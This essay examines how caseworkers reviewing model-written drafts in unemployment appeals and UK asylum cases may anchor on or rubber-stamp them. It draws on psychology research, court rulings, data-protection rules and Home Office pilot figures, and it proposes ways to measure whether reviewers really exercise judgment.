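# Anchoring and rubber-stamping when caseworkers sign model-written drafts

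## How a model-written draft reaches the official who signs it

Agencies and courts decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as whether a laid-off worker gets unemployment benefit or whether someone who has fled a country gets asylum. In each case the law gives an official the power to decide, and that official usually has to write down the decision and the reasons for it. In the past few years, some agencies and courts have begun to use large language models, AI systems that produce text, for part of this writing. The model writes a draft before the official has reviewed the case. The draft proposes an outcome, sets out reasons or summarises the facts. The official then reviews the draft and approves, changes or rejects it. Formal approval, or sign-off, turns the draft into a decision with legal force.

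Nevada has adopted a tool of this kind, built with Google, for unemployment appeals, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The UK Home Office uses a model to summarise asylum interviews. Both governments stress that a human still makes the decision, which is legally true, but an official can sign a draft simply because it is there, without weighing the case. Ratification, or rubber-stamping, is sign-off that would have followed whether or not the draft was right, and it looks the same on paper as sign-off based on judgment.

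### One appeal, from file to letter

The following appeal is invented, but its steps come from *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's own account of its tool.

Colin Pruett picked orders in a warehouse on the day shift. In March his employer moved him to nights. He has two small children and nobody to look after them after six, so three weeks later he resigned and claimed unemployment benefit. The agency refused because he had left by choice. Under the rule, which is also invented, a worker who quits can still get benefit if he had good cause, which means that the employer changed the job substantially and that the worker raised the problem and gave the employer a reasonable chance to fix it. Pruett appeals, and Joan Haddow, an appeals referee, holds a video hearing with him and his former supervisor.

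Software turns the recording into a 31-page transcript. A clerk uploads it with the exhibits, including the resignation email and a photograph of a text message on Pruett's phone. He sent the message to the supervisor nine days before he quit, asking to go back to day shifts because he had no childcare. At the hearing Pruett said "I did ask her," but the software transcribed this as "I didn't ask her," so Haddow could object even before the model starts writing.

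Next the model extracts the facts. It has the garbled line and the supervisor's testimony that she cannot remember any conversation about the shift, but it gets nothing from the photograph. So it writes, "The claimant did not raise the schedule change with the employer before resigning." Haddow can dispute this finding because an exhibit proves it false. Even without the exhibit, the supervisor testified only that she cannot remember a conversation, not that it never happened. Haddow also watched the claimant and the supervisor speak, and is responsible for deciding whom to believe.

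The model then looks up the statute and earlier decisions and applies them to its findings. It could pick the wrong provision or misread the right one, for instance by treating "raised the problem" as requiring a written complaint. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, when Nevada tried its tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and missed some of the documents, as with the overlooked exhibit. The agency's director says the agency has since fixed these faults.

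The model then applies the rule to the findings and proposes upholding the refusal. Haddow might accept every finding and citation and still disagree, because deciding what is "substantial" or "reasonable" takes judgment. Finally, the model writes the letter, including the reasons for the decision. Haddow could agree with the outcome but reject the reasons. They matter to Pruett, who will use them to decide whether to go to court, and to the court if he does.

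Haddow now has the letter on her screen. She can sign it, edit it, write her own, or ask Pruett for a clearer copy of the photograph. She can also decide not to use a draft for this case at all. The EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be supplied in a form that lets the human overseer decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

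One misheard word produced a false finding. Because of that finding, the case failed the legal test, which led to the refusal and the reasons given for it. The letter is internally consistent, so checking whether the reasons support the outcome won't reveal the mistake. Haddow can catch it only by checking the file.

### Three kinds of draft

Not every system goes all the way to a letter, and what the reviewer has to check depends on where the system stops.

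Some drafts only summarise the facts. The Home Office tool, for example, condenses the asylum interview and proposes no outcome. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) presents it as an aid that cannot replace any part of the decision. A reviewer has to check the summary against the source for both errors and important omissions. Checking for errors is manageable, since a reviewer who doubts a sentence can look at the transcript. Omissions are much harder to catch because there is no sentence to doubt. If the model had given Haddow only a summary that left out the text message, she could have reasoned carefully, written every word herself, and still refused Pruett. The Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from a British digital-rights organisation, makes this objection to the asylum tools, arguing that the summary shapes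 what the caseworker sees and that a human signature at the end does not undo that.

A recommended outcome can be as short as "uphold refusal" with a line of explanation. That leaves very little text to check, so the reviewer has to work out the right outcome from the whole file and then compare it with the recommendation. It is tempting to start from the recommendation instead and look for a reason to depart from it, which is a different and easier task. If Haddow hadn't seen the recommendation, she would want to know whether Pruett had good cause, but once she has seen it, she may only ask whether anything in the file stands out against refusal.

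A full decision with reasons contains both a set of facts and an outcome, so it has the problems of both. It also contains an argument that the reviewer will adopt as her own if she signs. She has to check each finding against the record and each rule against current law, then decide whether the outcome follows from them and whether the reasons given are her own. This is also the kind of draft that a reviewer can most easily edit at length without making those checks. Haddow could correct a date, soften a harsh sentence and cut a paragraph, and still leave the finding about the schedule change in the letter.

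### Anchoring and automation bias

Two ideas from psychology come up constantly in discussions of this kind of review, and they are not the same idea.

Anchoring is the pull of a first-seen answer on a later judgment. The standard demonstration comes from a 1974 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, in which people estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. An experimenter first spun a wheel of fortune in front of them to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. Although they had seen the number come from a wheel, it affected their answers. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

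Tversky and Kahneman also found that people can supply their own anchor. They gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers starting from 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people calculate the first few steps and then adjust too little from the partial result. A referee who forms a view from the first page of a file can anchor on that view in the same way, so removing the model's draft would not make Haddow's reading free of anchors.

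Automation bias means following a machine's output when the available evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the concept is older than language models and comes largely from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, divided the resulting mistakes into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. Haddow makes an omission error if she never opens the photograph because the draft does not mention it. She makes a commission error if she opens it, reads the message and signs the refusal anyway.

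Skitka's team measured both types of error with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses; they knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and these students missed 2.44 of them on average, against 0.18 for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges. On six other events the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The aid made its own failures much harder to catch, yet students who had it did better across all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84. The error rates of undergraduates on a flight simulator should not be applied to lawyers reviewing files, but the same two types of error occur in that work.

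### Relying too much and too little

Unlike the number on the wheel, which carried no information about the United Nations, a draft from a decent system carries a good deal of information about the case, so moving towards it may be sensible. Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that following a source is not a bias if someone has good grounds to think it is usually right, even on the occasions when it turns out to be wrong.

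An example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose drafts propose the right outcome nine times in ten, the success rate that Nevada's contract required. Suppose also that Haddow, working alone, is right eight times in ten, and that her mistakes are independent of the model's. The answer is yes or no, so when the two differ, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the draft is right and Haddow is wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The draft is therefore right in 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, of their disagreements. So if Haddow has only a vague sense that the case should go the other way, the draft is more likely to be right.

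If Haddow has the text message, which settles the disputed point, she might be right 98 times in 100. The same calculation then puts the chance that the draft is right when they disagree at 0.018/0.116, or about 16%. So a draft's general record is a poor reason to override specific evidence, and the review's value depends mostly on whether the reviewer finds some. The calculation also assumes that Haddow's mistakes are independent of the model's. If she took her facts from the model's summary, they are not, and her agreement with the draft is very weak evidence that it is right.

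Over-reliance is accepting a wrong draft when the reviewer had the means to know better. Under-reliance is rejecting or altering a draft that was right. Collins thinks under-reliance is the more common failure in statistical prediction, and cites a 2018 forecasting experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. People who could adjust a model's forecasts by up to a fixed amount gained nothing from doing so, and in another version of the task they made larger errors than the model alone. It is unclear how much of this applies to a benefit appeal, where the referee may have seen something the model did not. But a referee who distrusts and rewrites every draft will turn some correct decisions into wrong ones, even though they never rubber-stamp anything. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware that they may over-rely on a system's output, but has no matching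 clause about under-reliance.

### Why agencies want drafts

The reasons are mostly practical. Files are long, and Home Office interview transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Cases pile up: Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, link the Brazilian courts' early move into AI to one of the highest litigation rates in the world. And much of the writing is repetitive. Ferrari and colleagues describe judges who read hundreds of pages that differ from the last case in a few details and then write nearly the same judgment again. (Their source for that description is IBM, which sells systems to courts, though few people who have worked in a high-volume tribunal would find it surprising.)

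These reasons also affect how well the review can work. Three variables are worth following from here on. One is caseload pressure, meaning the number of cases waiting for each official and the targets that come with them. An agency short of staff has the most to gain from drafts but the fewest people to check them. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the judgment in its title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture.

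That pressure limits review time, the minutes an official spends on a case once the draft exists. At two minutes a page, the transcript of Pruett's hearing takes about an hour to read. If Haddow has twenty minutes for the whole appeal, she cannot read it all, however conscientious she is, and the draft was meant to save her that reading.

Draft fluency, meaning how smooth and assured the text is regardless of whether it is right, also matters. A junior clerk who could not make out the photograph might have written an awkward sentence about it or put a question mark in the margin, and Haddow would have known where to look. The model's sentence about the schedule change is as clear as the rest of the letter, so its wording gives Haddow no sign that it needs checking.

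## How to tell judgment from ratification

Suppose Haddow signs the refusal and Pruett suspects she never judged his case. Courts dealt with complaints like his long before language models existed, because senior officials have always signed papers their staff wrote.

### Legal tests

The best-known American rule comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards, and the statute required him to hold a "full hearing" first. The agencies alleged that an examiner took the evidence, an acting secretary listened to the argument, and the Secretary signed the order without having heard or read the evidence or the argument, relying on conversations with his staff. The Supreme Court held that the agencies could have the order set aside if they proved this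 because, as Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "the one who decides must hear."

An official can hear a case, in this sense, without sitting in the room. Staff may collect, sift and analyse the evidence, as long as the official who makes the decision considers and appraises it. It also wasn't enough for the government to show that the evidence supported the findings. Courts defer to an official's findings because they assume the official drew them from the evidence, so a decision can be correct and still invalid. The order also stated that the Secretary had given the whole record "careful consideration". The Court refused to treat such statements as conclusive, because officials could then meet the requirement by asserting that they had met it. The same reasoning would apply to a box on Haddow's screen marked "I have reviewed this draft".

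By the time the case returned in 1938, the Secretary had testified about his part in the order. He had "dipped into" the transcript of about 10,000 pages "from time to time to get its drift", read the agencies' briefs and the oral argument at home, and talked to his officials. He then signed 180 findings drafted by the department's Bureau of Animal Industry, changing only a few of the rates. When lawyers asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he answered much as a reviewer might describe work on a draft, saying that it represented his "own independent reactions to the findings of the men in the Bureau".

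The US Supreme Court let this pass. It assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, and it declined to probe his mental processes. It struck down the order because the agencies never saw the bureau's findings until he had signed them, and so had no chance to contest them. (Had Pruett seen the draft before Haddow signed it, he would have objected at once to the sentence about the schedule change.)

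In 1941 the agencies were challenging a later order, and the trial court let them question the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his subordinates. The US Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned about this, just as a judge should not be. American officials in his position have a duty to consider the evidence, but the people affected usually can't prove a breach by asking the official how he decided. State benefit appeals have their own statutes, but Pruett's lawyer might well be refused too if he asked to question Haddow about the photograph.

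An Australian court faced a more extreme case, in which nobody had thought about what a letter promised. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to waive the interest. The officer handling the request typed some details into a computer template, and the system produced and sent a letter that the officer had not read. The office agreed in the letter to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid. In 2016 the office decided to waive only a very small part of the interest, and Pintarich argued that the office had already waived nearly all of it in the letter.

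In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges read the letter as Pintarich had, but two ruled against him. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the case, notes that the majority took these two elements from an earlier immigration judgment. The dispute in that case was about when a tribunal member's decision became final, and nobody doubted that he had made up his mind.

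The third judge, Kerr, thought this a poor basis for a general rule. He objected that an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what an officer had privately been thinking, and he compared the case to an official who signs a dictated letter without noticing that it has come back wrong. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted it because agencies were coming to rely so much on automated systems. Model-written drafts make his doubt look reasonable.

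The majority's test is also very easy to pass. If Haddow glances at the draft and thinks "refuse, fine", she has reached a conclusion by a mental process. People in Pruett's position may not want a stricter test, since in *Pintarich* the lack of a mental process let the agency go back on its word.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has looked at how people use an automated output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an 825 million euro fine on Uber to this article. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the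 SCHUFA case, as the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It described its methods in broad terms, withheld the details as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores. The judges reasoned that any narrower reading would leave applicants with no one to explain the score. SCHUFA would not owe them an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

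A recommendation that officials nearly always adopt looks much like the SCHUFA score. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner similarly likened AI systems that help prepare decisions to credit agencies. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, while a government agency may run its own drafting tool. The judges also set no threshold for "strongly".

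### Meaningful human involvement

British law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a phrase already common in discussions of Article 22. This definition comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the article with more permissive rules that took effect on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the phrase in March 2026. In November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), it still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

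The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change and have the power to change it. The reviewer should also be trained well enough to understand the system's limits, and should consider the data behind the decision. Every decision needs this review, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions without human involvement. Typing in data for the system to process doesn't count as involvement, which would rule out the officer in *Pintarich*. Organisations should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

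Much of this concerns the reviewer's position, as does the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to override a system. An auditor could establish from job descriptions and training records that Haddow can change a draft before it takes effect. It is much harder to establish whether she considered the photograph on the day she signed, and a ticked box in the record isn't enough to show that she did. In one of the ICO's examples of sufficient involvement, a manager reviews an employee's clocking-in data as well as the system's flag before issuing a warning for lateness.

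Organisations benefit from reading "meaningful" generously, because a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions and their safeguards don't apply. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that employers can either accept that they are making automated decisions and apply the safeguards, or redesign the process so that a person is meaningfully involved. An agency that finds both options expensive may be tempted to call the existing signature meaningful. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains that the guidance covers an extremely narrow area because it leaves out every decision with meaningful involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

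### What an acceptance rate can show

An agency checking its reviewers will probably start with the acceptance rate, the share of drafts they sign without substantive changes. The finding about German banks in the SCHUFA case was a rate of this kind. The rate depends partly on how good the drafts are, so the agency can't assume that 99% means rubber-stamping or that 85% means real review.

Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer notices and changes, and let *f* be the share of right drafts that the reviewer wrongly changes. Reviewers sign the right drafts that they leave alone and the wrong drafts that they miss, so:

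acceptance rate = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

If reviewers never spoil a correct draft, *f* is zero, and the rate can only vary within these limits:

| Drafts that are right | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches half | Reviewer catches none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| 98% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

If 90% of drafts are right, a perfect reviewer accepts 90% of them, while one who signs everything accepts 100%. If 98% are right, the gap is only two percentage points, and chance can easily hide it. A batch of 100 such drafts has about a 13% chance of containing no errors, in which case a perfect reviewer would also sign every one. When 90% are right, that chance is about 1 in 38,000. So an agency learns less from its acceptance rate as drafts improve. A rise in that rate from 95% to 99% might mean that reviewers have stopped reading, or that they still catch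 half the errors but the drafts have improved.

A low acceptance rate isn't reassuring either, because wrongful changes also lower it. Suppose two referees review drafts that are right 98% of the time. One corrects every error and leaves the correct drafts alone, so she accepts 98%. The other misses every error and reverses the outcome in 2% of the correct drafts, so he accepts 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02, or 98.04%. The agency could not tell them apart by acceptance rate, although she gets every case right and he gets about 4% wrong.

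The catch rate distinguishes judgment from ratification, but to calculate it the agency has to know which drafts were wrong. Appeals expose some errors, though a claimant who wins by mistake has no reason to appeal. The agency could have a second official redo a sample of cases from scratch. If 98% of drafts are right, that official would have to redo about 5,000 cases to find 100 wrong drafts, and would make mistakes too.

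### Draft dependence and good advice

Draft dependence is a more direct measure, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The agency gives the same case to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, one with a draft that allows the claim and the other with a draft that refuses it. Draft dependence is the share of the first group who allow the claim minus the share of the second group who do. Suppose 100 referees get copies of Pruett's file. Of the 50 with a favourable draft, 45 allow his appeal, and of the 50 with an unfavourable draft, 20 do. Draft dependence is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. A value of zero means the draft makes no difference to the outcome, and a value of one means it determines the outcome. An agency would have to run this test on closed files, since it can't assign drafts to live claimants at random.

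A careful caseworker can also get a high score, so a high score does not prove rubber-stamping. In the earlier calculation, drafts were right nine times in ten, more often than Haddow working alone. If she knows this and has no other information about which is right when she and the draft disagree, her best policy is to follow the draft. Her outcome then changes whenever the draft does, so her draft dependence is one even if she has read every page.

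Collins makes this objection in detail against a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class and told them that an AI model was 85% accurate. The model was that accurate in the practice round, but only about 60% accurate on the main task of the second experiment. Where the model was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who had no model, and Rastogi and colleagues counted this as a harm from anchoring. But the workers had good reason to trust the model, and unless they ignored it completely, its errors were bound to make some of their predictions worse. They also did much better than the unaided group where the model was right. Collins points out that whatever made workers less likely to follow bad advice also made them less likely to follow good advice, so overall accuracy barely changed.

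A test of draft dependence has the same weakness. If every case comes with two opposite drafts, half the drafts are wrong by design, while reviewers reasonably expect about one in ten to be wrong. The test therefore penalises them for trusting drafts to a degree that would serve them well in their normal work. Researchers also can't tell from disagreement alone, Collins notes, whether someone starts at the machine's answer and adjusts too little or defers to the machine unless there is a clear reason not to, and these two habits call for different remedies.

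Seeded errors, which are known mistakes that the agency plants in drafts, help distinguish trust from ratification. For this purpose, the file should clearly disprove the error. Pruett's draft would work because the photograph disproves its finding about the schedule change. A referee who trusts the drafts but also reads the file will find his text message. Evidence that strong outweighs the drafts' good record, so she should depart from the draft, while a referee who ratifies will sign it. The agency should also give other reviewers the same file with a correct draft, to check that those who catch the error aren't simply changing everything. It should keep seeded drafts rare so that reviewers' normal trust in the drafts stays justified. Agencies can also use seeded errors to keep reviewers alert, but here they are only for measurement.

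If a referee has twenty minutes and a mistake would take an hour to find, missing it shows little about her willingness to judge. An office that catches wrong dates may still miss omitted documents. The catch rate also covers many cases, while the ICO expects meaningful involvement in each one and Pruett cares only about his own. For a single decision, an agency has to look for evidence of the review, such as whether Haddow opened the photograph before she signed.

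A referee can rely on the drafts for rational reasons and still not have decided the case. In a harder version of Collins's objection, she reasons that when 98% of drafts are right, opening the exhibits isn't worth the time. That could be a sensible way to get most cases right with little effort, and it seems wrong to call it a bias. But she would have signed Pruett's refusal whether or not it was right, which is what ratification means, and under the 1936 *Morgan* rule she has not considered the evidence.

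### Three hard cases

If Haddow reads every file in full, checks each finding and agrees with all hundred drafts in a month when the drafts are good, her acceptance rate is 100%, the same as that of someone who never opens a file. Her draft dependence might also be high in close cases, where she sensibly gives weight to the draft. She looks different only in cases that the file settles, where she reaches the same outcome whichever draft she gets and catches the seeded errors. An agency that disciplined referees for accepting too many drafts would punish her for receiving good ones, and might teach her to make a few changes for show.

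Now suppose the caseworker is in a hurry and edits only the style. She shortens the paragraphs, corrects a date and makes the refusal sound kinder. Software that compared the draft with the final letter would find heavy editing, and her file would contain a record of human involvement. In 1938 the government's lawyers used this kind of evidence when they cited three rates the Secretary had altered as proof of his independent judgment. His changes were substantive, but hers leave the finding about the schedule change in place. By the definition used here she has accepted the draft, because she would also have signed one with the opposite finding after similar edits.

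Finally, suppose Haddow makes up her mind at the end of the hearing, before the draft exists. When the draft arrives, she sees that it proposes the same outcome and signs it within thirty seconds, without edits. In the system's logs this would look like a clear case of rubber-stamping, but her draft dependence is zero because she would have rejected a draft that proposed a different outcome. She may even rely on drafts too little, since in a close case a draft that disagreed with her would be a good reason to think again. The agency could tell that she had reached her own judgment only if she had written it down before she saw the draft.

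The caseworker has judged the outcome but not the reasons. Suppose she thought the shift change too minor to justify quitting, but the letter refuses Pruett because he never complained. She has then signed a letter giving a reason she never considered, much as the Australian tax officer sent out a promise he had not read. Pruett might go to court to fight a finding that played no part in her decision. Seeding drafts with the wrong outcome would not expose this problem, because she would catch every one. The agency would have to plant a false finding in a draft whose outcome is right.

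## When a summary decides which facts the caseworker reads

Planting a false finding in a draft tests whether a reviewer checks what the draft says, but not whether she would notice a missing fact. When the draft is a summary of the facts, omissions may be the greater danger. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which summarises asylum interviews, carries this risk.

### One answer in an asylum interview

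To get refugee status in the UK, a claimant must show more than danger at home. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, describes a two-stage test. The caseworker first decides whether the claimant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or a political opinion, that could cause him to fear persecution, and whether he does fear it. If so, she then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that he would face persecution if he went back.

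Suppose a claimant named Nadir Selim ran a bakery. Men came every month to collect money from him. They doubled the price, and when he couldn't pay, they burned down the bakery and threatened to kill him. At question 68 of 130, his interviewer asks why the price went up. Selim replies, "They told me that if I could afford bread for the students in the square, I could afford to pay them." He doesn't mention that the students were protesting against the government, because he thinks it's obvious. The interviewer moves on to the fire.

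The model writes in its summary, "The claimant fears a gang that extorted money from his business, burned it down and threatened his life." All of this is true, but on these facts Selim is a victim of ordinary crime. Gwen Pask, the caseworker, did not conduct the interview. She finds no political opinion or other qualifying characteristic, so his claim to be a refugee fails at the first stage. If she had read the answer about the bread, she would have had to consider whether the men were punishing him for supporting the protesters.

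If the summary had contained a false sentence, such as "The claimant had no connection with the student protests", Pask could have searched the transcript for "students" and found question 68. When a fact is omitted, she has nothing to search for, so she has to read all 130 answers to make sure that nothing is missing.

The gap in the summary can also affect what the caseworker looks up next. The Home Office has a second tool, Asylum Policy Search, which answers caseworkers' typed questions by finding and summarising official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. After reading Selim's summary, Pask would ask this tool about gangs and extortion. The answer might be accurate but contain nothing about the protests.

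Language models have tended to lose answers like Selim's. The legal opinion cites research from 2024 in which models neglected the middle of long texts and struggled with implied meaning. Both Home Office tools run on GPT-4o, a model from that year, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. A newer model would probably drop fewer facts, but false statements may disappear sooner than omissions. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, mentions an informal test of four chatbots on health questions in which the errors had gone but the omissions remained.

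Linking each sentence of a summary to the transcript would make false sentences quicker to catch. It wouldn't help Pask, because the summary leaves out question 68 and so has no sentence that would link to it. The lawyers who wrote the opinion suggest an index instead, which would list the paragraphs that mention torture, for example, and leave the caseworker to read the claimant's own words. An index would remove the risk of a misleading paraphrase, but it too could leave out question 68.

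### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office piloted the summarisation tool in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. The pilot ran in two eight-week phases, one in May and June and the other in September and October. Two other units tried Asylum Policy Search between October and December. In both pilots, caseworkers with the tool and a comparison group without it logged their own cases.

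| | Asylum Case Summarisation | Asylum Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

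Caseworkers saved the 23 minutes when reviewing transcripts. This was a 32% saving, which implies that the review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Caseworkers said the summaries refreshed their memory and helped them understand what the claim was about. But the summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said that they saved little time as a result. Only 42% of survey respondents thought the summary had the right amount of information.

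The Home Office also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Ministers and campaigners have repeated this figure, but it probably represents six people, since only 26 survey replies counted. For Asylum Policy Search, the Home Office published no error rate, only users' opinions. 79% were confident that its answers accurately reflected the country notes, and 5%, or about two people, were not confident in its accuracy.

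### Why the pilot has no catch rate

Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists checked them all and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. This was sensible because the claims were real, but it meant the pilot couldn't measure how often caseworkers would catch such faults. The 23-minute saving applies only to summaries the specialists had already checked, and it doesn't include the specialists' time.

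The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions either. Assessors re-examined a sample from each group using Calibre, the department's quality-assurance tool, and upheld a similar share in both. They didn't trace any of the failures to the summaries. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size, but even a check of every logged case would have been a weak test. About half of decisions across the main asylum units were satisfactory that year, according to the chief inspector of borders and immigration's report *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026). At that pass rate, with groups of 334 and 95 cases, a gap of up to 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If summaries led to a wrong decision in one case in fifty, the pilot would almost certainly have missed it.

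From Calibre's data for the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office got 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers are responsible for checking the specialists' quality work, but some units weren't doing these checks.

The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether they relied too heavily on the summaries. None felt that a summary had influenced or could influence their decisions. Pask would have given the same answer in good faith. She never saw the reply about the bread, so she can't know that its absence changed her decision. The Home Office could have tested for this influence by giving caseworkers a closed file and a summary with one important answer removed.

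### From the pilot to every caseworker

Asylum Policy Search went to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025, and Asylum Case Summarisation followed on 27 April 2026. A week before that launch, the minister, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, answered a parliamentary question about the tools' error rates by repeating the 9% and 23% from the pilot. Asked later how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris replied on 28 April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding, that quality checks cover whether they considered every document, and that the department was setting up ways to evaluate the tool and collect feedback. He did not mention any screening like the pilot's, in which specialists had caught the bad summaries. That job now fell mainly to caseworkers, and nobody had measured how well they could do it.

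Illingworth, drawing on Home Office replies to a freedom of information request, reports that specialists had checked 203 summaries since the launch, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The other 19 are unexplained, though specialists may have flagged them without failing them. Summaries that failed or were flagged went to a second review, where 30 of the 56 examined failed again. The Open Rights Group calculates failure rates of 22% at the first stage and 15% after the second, and calls both significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

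The comparison is less reliable because the two checks used different standards. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. In the later check, according to the Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists judge it useless for orienting a caseworker, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score doesn't make a summary fail. Selim's summary would have a good chance of passing, since it is consistent with the transcript and outlines a claim clearly. The 22% may therefore leave out some of the most harmful summaries. It is also unclear how the specialists chose the 203, so the figure may not represent summaries in general.

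The Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries, based on about 70,000 cases over four months. The percentage may be much too low, since only 62,171 cases were awaiting a first decision in September 2025 and the tool seems unlikely to have summarised 70,000 interviews in four months. Even so, 203 summaries is a small sample for a national system. Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an inbox, and Illingworth found that it had received seven reports in four months. If anything like a fifth of summaries are faulty, caseworkers either aren't noticing most of the faults or aren't reporting them.

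Asylum Policy Search gets even less oversight. Tuckett found that the tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied", and a minister confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office had stopped testing it. The Home Office does say that caseworkers using the tool must open the full country note before deciding, but they can open the note without reading it.

### Does the summary replace a step?

The Home Office still tells its critics that the tools replace no part of the decision. In October 2026 a spokesperson told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the tools only to help them navigate interview records and policy information (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). If Pask reads the whole transcript, she finds question 68, and the gap in the summary does no harm. According to the Open Rights Group opinion,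 there would likewise be no legal problem if caseworkers properly considered all the source material.

They doubt that caseworkers check summaries against the full transcript. Doing so would use up the time a summary saves, and the 23 minutes came out of time spent on transcripts. This isn't conclusive, because people can read faster when they already know the outline of a story. Many caseworkers have also heard the claimant's answers in person. In Tuckett's survey, 73% said that their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the same person conducts the interview and decides the claim. But the evaluation didn't measure how much of each transcript caseworkers read, and Tuckett found that managers had put output ahead of quality for years.

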